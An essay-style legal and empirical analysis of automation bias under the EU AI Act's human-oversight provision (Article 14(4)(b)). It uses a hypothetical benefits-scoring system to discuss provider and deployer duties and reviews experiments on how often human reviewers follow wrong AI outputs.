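Automation bias is much older than today's AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier name aviation as a field where researchers have documented it well. In the 1990s, psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots worked with automated aids and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person follows a wrong output although other information contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning while the other instruments look normal. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a crew that relies on alerts may fail to notice that the aircraft has left its assigned altitude.

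Both errors can happen in the town hall. The caseworker commits an error of commission if she refuses aid because the software has counted a lodger's wages, even though the payslip in the file is in the lodger's name. She commits an error of omission if the software, which marks applications as urgent when it finds an eviction notice, fails to recognise one that a family photographed with a phone, and she sees no mark and leaves the family in the ordinary queue. In the second case she has followed no recommendation, so a warning about wrong scores would not have helped her.

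The Act's definition fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because it refers to relying on "the output". But staff who know that the system marks urgent cases will read an empty field as "not urgent", so it makes sense to treat the empty field as part of the output, though a supplier could argue that a missing mark is not an output.

### Confirmation bias, justified trust and algorithm aversion

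Confirmation bias leads a person to seek support for a belief she already holds, whereas in automation bias the belief comes from the system. To tell them apart, one could give comparable caseworkers the same file, with a score of 41 for some and 74 for others. If their decisions follow the score in both directions, automation bias is the likelier explanation. If caseworkers who distrust self-employed applicants accept the 41 but question the 74, they are using the system to confirm what they already thought. The two biases can reinforce each other. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS paper on oversight, mentions both.

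Relying on a system is not a bias if the reliance matches the system's accuracy. An earlier version of the paper by Laux and Ruschemeier accordingly defines automation bias as trusting a system's suggestions "overly and unjustifiably". Suppose the scores are right in 99 of 100 cases for pensioners, but only in 80 of 100 for self-employed parents. A caseworker who checks the pensioners' files quickly and the parents' files thoroughly trusts the system to a justified degree in both groups. If she only glances at every file, she over-relies on the system for the parents. She can adjust her checks in this way only if she knows where the system is less accurate. The Act's wording is broader, since it also covers relying "automatically" on a score that happens to be right.

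Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is discounting an algorithm's output even where it is more accurate than a person. It can begin when someone sees the algorithm make a mistake. A caseworker who once catches the error with the lodger's wages may afterwards distrust every income figure on her screen. France's data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), describes blind acceptance and rejection on principle as rigid attitudes, either of which can make the results worse than those of the system alone.

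### What the sentence contains

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 14(4) concerns how the provider delivers the system, so point (b) binds the town hall's supplier. Overseers must be "enabled" to remain aware, so the supplier must give them the opportunity. The sentence requires awareness of a "possible tendency" but does not require anyone to reduce it. The word "remain" matters because a slide in the caseworker's first week of training is unlikely to keep her aware in her second year. Point (b) applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the town hall's scoring system does.

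Even specialist summaries change what the duty requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* refers to "ensuring" that overseers remain aware, which would make the supplier responsible for whether the caseworker actually stays aware. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents the duty as one for deployers.

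The drafting history does little to explain the reference to automation bias, which was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, and the Act names no other. The fullest explanation they found is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. The Parliament referred to experiments and called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to "overcome such automation bias". The final recitals do not repeat this. Supporters of a strong duty can cite the opinion as evidence of the provision's purpose, but opponents can answer that the legislators had the word "overcome" available but chose "remain aware".

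### A duty to warn or a duty to take measures that work

Point (b) can be read as only a duty to warn, because it requires that a person be enabled to remain aware, and she may not use the means she is given. Its only stated goal is awareness, which concerns what she knows, whereas over-reliance is something she does. The legislators wrote stronger duties elsewhere, for example in Article 14(5), which requires measures that "ensure" a second check of biometric matches. They also had reason to be cautious, because the causes of automation bias and the remedies for it are uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that this scientific uncertainty could explain the weak wording. On this reading, the supplier complies once it has told the caseworkers, clearly and more than once, that they may rely on the score too much.

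Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*. The opening words of Article 14(4) support them, since they tie the listed abilities, including awareness of automation bias, to "the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". Awareness is therefore a means to effective oversight, and a provider must find out whether its measures made anyone aware to know whether it has met that standard. Awareness is also meant to reduce the bias. If it proves insufficient alone, they conclude, the provider must adopt proportionate measures, based on current research, that reduce the bias.

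For the town hall's supplier, the difference is considerable:

| Reading of Article 14(4)(b) | What the supplier must do | When it breaches the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell caseworkers about the bias in the instructions and on the screen | The warning is missing, or so hidden that nobody sees it |
| Actual awareness | Also check that the warning has worked | Caseworkers cannot explain when they are likely to over-rely on a score, and the supplier never asked |
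| Measures that work | Also reduce the bias as far as is proportionate | In trials, caseworkers miss most of the wrong scores, and the supplier changes nothing |

A supplier can write a warning about automation bias in an afternoon, but testing whether its measures work takes longer. It has to watch caseworkers use the system on files that include some wrong scores and count how many of the errors they miss. It may then have to redesign the screen and repeat the test.

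The last step in Laux and Ruschemeier's argument is the weakest. "Effectively" describes oversight as a whole, and "aware" does not easily mean "less biased". But the supplier gains little from this objection, because Article 14(1) directly requires it to build a system that people can effectively oversee. If caseworkers who have read every warning still approve most of the wrong scores, the supplier may have satisfied point (b), but it has not satisfied Article 14(1). Point (b) is better understood as a minimum, and a supplier that meets it still has to meet the rest of Article 14.

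The non-binding guidance and the draft standard also seem to call for more than a notice. AESIA's guide lists "Awareness. Forced error" as a single heading among its measures. The draft standard on human oversight has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, according to the contents list published by DIN. But both clauses fit on one page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification take up three.

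### Causes that the provider does not control

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a mismatch between the legal duty and the causes of automation bias. The psychological literature treats the bias mainly as a problem of attention. It assumes that contributing factors include the interface's design and the information it shows, as well as training, workload, task difficulty, the social environment, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Tiredness and conscientiousness also matter. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, while a town hall using the system sets the caseload, organises the training, and decides who does the job and who answers for mistakes.

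Suppose two towns buy the same system. The first gives its caseworkers ten minutes per file and the second gives them two, and over-reliance becomes a problem only in the second. If a family there complains about the oversight, the wording of Article 14(4)(b) supports both the supplier, which can point out that the same screen works well in the first town, and the second town, which can reply that the provision does not bind it.

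Laux and Ruschemeier trace this division to European product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product. Negotiators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not do so. Data protection law does not close the gap either. The supplier and the town hall both have duties concerning oversight, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this does not make them jointly responsible for the data processing unless a contract provides for it, since a company that only supplies the system has no influence over how a particular office processes data.

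The supplier can influence how the town hall works through the instructions for use, which the town hall must follow under Article 26(1). According to VDE, the planned content of the oversight standard included organisational measures and competence requirements for the instructions. A supplier could therefore write, "No caseworker should review more than 40 files a day." But it has a commercial reason to leave such a limit out, because town halls buy these systems to save staff time and a competitor's system without the limit would look cheaper.

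The fundamental rights impact assessment is also relevant, at least for town halls and other deployers that have to carry one out. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A draft explanatory notice covers how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The authority could then see what the second town had planned for its caseworkers.

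### Whether Article 26(2) extends the duty to deployers

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers already have a duty concerning automation bias, although Article 26 does not mention the bias. Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence, training and support without defining them. Article 14 concerns the same overseers, so it should help determine what they need. The legislators considered automation bias important enough to name in the binding text. An overseer who has never heard of it therefore lacks something necessary, and the deployer must make her aware of it to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this interpretation possible and plausible.

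The obvious counterargument is that Article 26 does not mention automation bias. The legislators added the express duty to assign competent overseers during the negotiations, when the draft of Article 14 already referred to automation bias, and they could have repeated the reference in Article 26 but did not. A breach of Article 26 can also lead to a fine, and a town hall could fairly object to being fined for breaching a duty that it would have to infer from another article addressed to someone else.

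For training, the argument of Laux and Ruschemeier is still convincing. The town hall has to train its caseworkers to oversee a scoring system, and that training should cover automation bias, the best-known way in which such oversight fails. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) also calls for organisational practices, training and technical safeguards to support oversight. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist's control points include awareness of automation bias and scenario-based training. The checklist concerns automated decision-making under data protection rules, so it does not interpret Article 26, but it makes it harder for a town hall to argue that such training is unnecessary.

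The argument is weaker for workload. Halving the caseload may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, so a duty to raise awareness would not require a smaller caseload. The town hall's critics do better to rely directly on the words "necessary support". A caseworker who has two minutes for a file that needs ten lacks support, whether or not she has automation bias. The Commission could settle part of this dispute in its promised guidelines on deployers' duties.

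### When a warning makes decisions worse

A caseworker who is repeatedly warned that the score may be wrong could start to reject scores that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong. Before the supplier adds its warnings, caseworkers correct 40 of the wrong scores and mistakenly reverse 10 of the 900 correct ones, so 70 families get a wrong decision (60 + 10). After the warnings, they correct 70 of the wrong scores but mistakenly reverse 60 correct ones. The number of wrong decisions rises to 90 (30 + 60), even though caseworkers catch more of the system's mistakes.

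In general, if a share *p* of the scores is wrong, a warning reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × (increase in the share of wrong scores corrected) > (1 − *p*) × (increase in the share of right scores reversed).

If one score in ten is wrong, caseworkers who reverse an extra 1% of the correct scores cancel out the benefit of correcting an extra 9% of the wrong ones. A warning can therefore do harm more easily when the system is more accurate.

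The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they affect applicants differently. If the caseworker reverses a correct recommendation to grant aid, a family goes without money it is entitled to, whereas if she reverses a correct refusal, the town hall pays too much. Overriding a recommendation also takes longer than accepting it, so families further down the queue wait longer.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14(4)(b) may give providers an incentive to encourage this overcorrection, for example by having the system display a message that its results may be wrong. The supplier would have evidence that it took automation bias seriously, while the mistaken overrides would harm the town hall and the applicants. A provider could instead anticipate how people will react and design the system to minimise the expected harm from errors, which Laux and Ruschemeier think goes beyond what the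 provision requires. But if the supplier raised the scores slightly because it expected caseworkers to mark them down, the caseworkers would no longer see the system's actual estimate.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion also do not cancel each other out. If one caseworker accepts every score and her colleague rejects every second one, their average override rate may look reasonable, but the families in both caseloads get poor decisions.

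One possible reply comes from Laux and Ruschemeier, who suggest that the law's focus on automation bias could express a choice to tolerate human error as long as the power to decide does not shift to AI systems. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a score has at least made the decision herself. On this view, some additional errors are acceptable in order to preserve human autonomy.

This reply explains why the Act names one bias and not its opposite, but it fits poorly with Article 14(2), which gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not keeping people in charge. The autonomy is also the caseworker's, while the family bears the consequences. A family may prefer a human decision because it can argue with a person, but it is unlikely to prefer a wrong human decision to a correct one based on a score. The reply gives the law a better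 reason to require a human decision where nobody can say which result is correct, for example when ranking two families by urgency.

### Standards that follow the research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards on oversight refer to the "state of research" on automation bias. Ideally, the clause would cover all research on human-AI interaction, so that providers also had to consider algorithm aversion and other biases where these matter more. Regulatory law already contains similar clauses on the state of technology.

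The benchmark would then change with the evidence. Suppose the supplier adds a panel that explains each score because studies in 2027 recommend it, but better studies in 2029 find that such panels make people accept more wrong scores. A standard that simply requires a panel would let the supplier leave it in place, while a state-of-research clause would require the supplier to notice the new findings and reconsider. The most thorough version would require an experiment on each oversight arrangement, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose that cost on every high-risk system. They suggest instead a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

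The main drawback is uncertainty, because suppliers follow standards to know in advance what will satisfy an authority, and a benchmark that keeps changing makes this harder. Small companies may not have anyone who can judge whether an experiment with students applies to experienced benefits staff. Findings may also conflict, and someone has to decide when a new result belongs to the state of research. A checklist with regular revision dates would solve some of these problems, though it would always lag somewhat behind the studies.

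Laux and Ruschemeier would have accepted such a clause in Article 14 itself, but in 2025 they thought an early amendment of the Act unlikely, so they turned to the standards. The EU did amend the Act in July 2026, but it left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and Article 14(4)(b) kept its wording. Standards remain the more realistic route, though Laux and Ruschemeier concede that industry interests may capture them. The European Ombudsman has asked for more transparency in the standard-setting process.

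A clause in the standard would also do little about the mismatch between providers and deployers. The draft on human oversight is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The standard might therefore require the supplier to keep up with the latest research on workload without requiring the town hall to change its rota.

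## How often people follow wrong outputs

To find out how often caseworkers follow wrong scores, the supplier and the town hall would have to count how many of the wrong scores caseworkers accept, not how many scores they accept overall, since most accepted scores may be right. Researchers measure this by giving people cases with known answers and making some of the outputs wrong. People followed about one in twelve of the wrong outputs in some of these experiments and most of them in others.

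### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight in hiring and lending, which both include high-risk uses under Annex III. They ran the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design. 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire" for the sums or lend to in the game. The screen showed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals earned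 more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

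The professionals did not defer much to either system. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

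The systems still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system had no such preference, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. Even a weak influence can have this effect if it always favours the same group. Suppose professionals make 1,000 hiring choices between a man and a woman, and the system's grades change only one choice in twenty. If every change favours the man, 50 women lose a job they would otherwise have got.

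The experiment shows that reviewers may fail to cancel out a system's bias even when they know about it and often disagree with the system. It is weaker evidence on whether they would catch a mistake in a particular file. A caseworker can see that a payslip is in the lodger's name, but nobody can tell from a single pair of applicants that a system favours men. The professionals also had no documents to check and nobody to telephone.

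In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. Without such guidance, reviewers may therefore override outputs to suit their own preferences and follow biased outputs that benefit the company.

### Physicians with wrong advice

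*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether doctors would follow wrong AI advice. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

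Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

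Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the three cases with error-free recommendations were unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of that advice. The trial cannot separate this benefit from the harm of being misled. It also doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

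*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) covers 736 decisions by 46 physicians on dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answer. Comparing their answers before and after shows how often the system helped and how often it harmed. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

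In 48 decisions, the physician was right and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of these cases, and the citations made a large difference to how often they did so. They kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the pattern matters for benefits offices, where software can cite the correct paragraph of the aid rules but apply it to the wrong income. A caseworker who checks only the paragraph would find it described correctly and could miss the error.

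### Noticing an error and acting on it

Some experiments measure separately whether reviewers notice errors and whether they change their decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then judged an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct outputs. But they rarely revised their own ratings, changing 17% when the system was right and 21% when it was wrong.

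These experts had already recorded their own ratings, so they could miss an error without adopting it, and the error often did no damage. In the town hall, the score becomes the decision when the caseworker accepts it, so an overlooked error leads directly to a wrong refusal.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging. If the AI risk estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the image correctly, they still followed the estimate in 19.4% of cases when deciding on the patient's care. They graded the image wrongly but made the right decision about care in only 4.3% of cases. A caseworker could similarly calculate a family's income correctly but still refuse aid because the system recommends refusal, and asking her what the family earns would not reveal the problem.

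### Why the rates differ so much

The difficulty of the task explains part of the variation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the advice on an easy item was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% probability of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Most participants could see the right answer themselves, which people reviewing a credit score or a prediction of reoffending often can't do.

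Reviewers do worse where the system is uncertain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI model had low confidence on 122 items and was wrong on 76 of them. Its answers helped people on the items where it was right but produced no meaningful gain where it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An organisation that sends reviewers only the cases its system is unsure about may be sending them those where the system's suggestions are most likely to mislead.

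The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The town hall's caseworkers also have an incentive to leave a wrong score uncorrected, since accepting a score is quicker than overriding it.

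*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affected medical experts who used AI advice to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it left the experts' estimates further from the truth. The researchers did not test this pattern statistically because there were so few changes.

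The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so the rate for wrong advice must have been higher. The same distinction makes a large difference in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which the system's output was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong output. This is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those with a wrong output. The 0.2% is more useful to a patient, who wants to know the overall risk, but the 10% is closer to a measure of oversight. Even the 10% probably leaves out pathologists who followed a wrong output but would have been wrong without it too.

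People can also override often and still oversee badly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice. Since correct advice was three times as common, they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. The interface affected how often participants followed the system but did not help them tell good advice from bad. A supplier that saw the override rate rise after a redesign could easily mistake this for better oversight.

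### When the system misses something

Most of these experiments test whether people follow a wrong recommendation, but an eye-tracking study of mammography also tested whether readers overlook cancers that the AI fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

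Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers had the tool (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). These differences are probably too small to explain the whole drop. Readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

Unexpectedly, on healthy images that the tool had marked, readers correctly ruled out cancer more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). One possible reason is that the tool showed a suspicion score next to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers. The study was small, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult ones. Still, the study suggests that testing caseworkers only with wrong recommendations would miss a serious risk. The supplier should also include a file with an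 eviction notice that the system failed to recognise.

### Earlier experiments

The best-known experiment in this field is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, some with false AI findings. Both grouped readers by experience:

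| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both studies, but completely only in the smaller one, where each percentage is based on 30 ratings. The mammography figures show that even experts can follow wrong advice, but not how often this happens at work. Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the result.

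Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may also be ordinary trust in advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. A town hall would therefore not necessarily remove the bias by replacing the score with a colleague's recommendation.

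In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three public administration experiments from the Netherlands. Participants had to assess teachers and saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches existing beliefs about a group.

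The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert. The result is encouraging, but officials elsewhere, or the same officials ten years later, may not be as careful.

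An average override rate can hide selective adherence. For example, a caseworker might accept every low score for immigrant families but question every low score for other families.

Researchers have also found that people can rely too little on algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. This finding does not easily explain why the professionals in Italy and Germany ignored good grades, because they complained that they got no feedback on whether the system was right. They told interviewers they considered themselves better at judging individual cases, which may be the simpler explanation.

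### Overrides in Poland and Spain

Officials rarely changed the results of three systems used by European public services. In Poland, employment advisers changed the category the system chose for a job seeker in 0.58% of cases, according to official data published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They departed from its result in 3.2% of cases, according to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper *La Vanguardia*.

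These figures do not prove automation bias, because careful officials would also seldom depart from a system that is usually right. Other officials may disagree with the system but be unable to act on it, like the Polish advisers whose managers hindered overrides. VioGén lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so its figure excludes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

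Officials also influence the result before it appears. In all three systems, the calculation used answers from an interview or a form that staff helped to complete. A police officer who is worried about a woman's safety can record the threats against her as more serious, and the system will then calculate a higher risk. The override statistics do not include this use of judgement.

The rate at which officials override a system's outputs limits how many of its errors they can have corrected. If they override a share *d* of the outputs, and a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, they correct at most *d*/*e* of the wrong ones. If the Polish system put 5% of job seekers in the wrong category, advisers who overrode 0.58% of the results corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. If it was wrong in 0.5% of cases, they could have corrected all the mistakes. The override rate is therefore informative only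 together with the system's error rate.

This error rate is often unknown and sometimes impossible to determine. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a main obstacle to proving automation bias, because many decisions have no agreed unbiased result to compare with. If police protect a woman because VioGén rates her risk as high and no attack follows, the protection may have worked or the risk may have been low from the start.

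More frequent overrides do not prove good oversight either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which US judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others that found frequent overrides. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm and others did worse, and both groups used information beyond the recommendation. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict whether they would misbehave before trial.

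The EDPS treats Durham police in England as a classic example of automation bias. From 2017, officers used a tool called HART to help decide whether to charge suspects or offer them rehabilitation, and they frequently followed its assessment. The EDPS relies on observers' descriptions and gives no rate, so the case doesn't show how common automation bias is.

### Loss of skill

Caseworkers who rely on scores for years may lose the ability to judge a file themselves, and those who started after the system was introduced may never develop it.

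The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

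A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the researchers did not assign examinations to periods at random, so the patients may have differed between periods. For example, once a centre has the tool, doctors might use it for the patients who most need it and examine the others without it. The result held after statistical adjustment, but this could only account for factors the researchers recorded. The study also does not show whether the endoscopists had lost a skill or had become less attentive without the tool. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse.

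In a separate randomised trial, also in Sánchez's review, a similar tool raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so the finding does not mean that patients were worse off with AI. Doctors can detect more with the tool while becoming worse at detection without it. This is a problem for oversight because the overseer's own skill matters most when the tool fails. The trade-off would be acceptable if the tool were always available and never missed anything.

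Sánchez's review includes no comparable measurement for any other medical specialty, and evidence from endoscopists may not apply to benefits staff. Endoscopists use a perceptual skill to look for growths on a moving image, whereas caseworkers mainly apply rules to documents. A caseworker might forget a rarely used exception but still read payslips as well as before.

### Rarer errors in stronger systems

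Both laboratory and field results show that people who may override a system often do not, and that this depends heavily on the task and the organisation. Beyond that, the two kinds of evidence do not confirm each other. The experiments show how people respond to outputs that researchers know are wrong, but usually in decisions without real consequences. The Polish and Spanish figures come from real decisions, but do not distinguish wrong outputs from right ones.

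Both physician experiments also used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In the tests by Chanda and colleagues on recent case reports, their system gave a wrong answer in about 38 of 100 cases with Llama 4 and in about 20 with GPT-5. Experiments in which a quarter or half of the outputs are wrong therefore resemble current systems less and less.

Rarer errors are probably easier to miss. In a 2005 visual search experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner, and this seems likely to apply to overseeing scores too, although that is a different task.

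The remaining errors may also look more convincing. In the dermatology study, the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support in its citations, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians therefore had good reason to trust answers that looked well supported, but that trust also led to most of the cases in which they gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice. If better models mainly eliminate the errors that look unsupported, overseers will lose their most useful warning sign.

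When wrong outputs become rarer, a smaller share of an overseer's objections is justified, even if she stays equally alert. Suppose a caseworker performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, who questioned 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If 250 of 1,000 scores are wrong, she questions 110 wrong scores and 75 correct ones, so most of her objections are justified. If only 20 are wrong, she questions about 9 wrong scores and 98 correct ones, so only about one objection in twelve is justified. She or her manager may conclude that she should object less often. If she does, she will probably miss more of the 20 wrong scores.

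Families could still be better off with the more accurate system. If the weaker system gets 250 of 1,000 scores wrong and caseworkers correct 40% of them, 150 errors remain. If the more accurate system gets 20 wrong and caseworkers correct only 10%, 18 remain. But the caseworkers then prevent only two wrong decisions per 1,000, and a town hall would have to follow about 5,000 applications to observe how they handle 100 wrong scores.

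## Measures meant to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

The simplest way to keep a score from influencing a caseworker is for the supplier to hide it until she enters a provisional decision, which she can then keep or change. Article 14(3)(a) lets a supplier build in this order, though Article 14 does not require it. The order also serves Article 14(4)(b), because the caseworker can compare her provisional decision with the score and see when the score has changed her mind.

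### Deciding before seeing the output

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used a simulated court to compare judging before and after seeing an AI assessment. They modelled the simulation on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, where staff confirm or modify a result already on the screen. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half saw a supposed AI system's assessment before giving their own, and the others judged first. The AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third.

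Among those who judged the third defendant before seeing the wrong assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group had not yet been exposed to the error, so this gap is not strong evidence for judging first. Once that group saw the assessment and could respond to it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. This difference was not statistically significant.

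Of 150 people, 25 accepted the wrong assessment outright and 67 settled on "medium". A caseworker might similarly read a file, decide on a full grant, then see a score that points to refusal and award half the money. An override count would include her decision as a success.

In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine easier cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen its assessment rated the defendant's guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. Agudo and colleagues also describe more favourable results from an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk, in which participants were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then gave a final answer.

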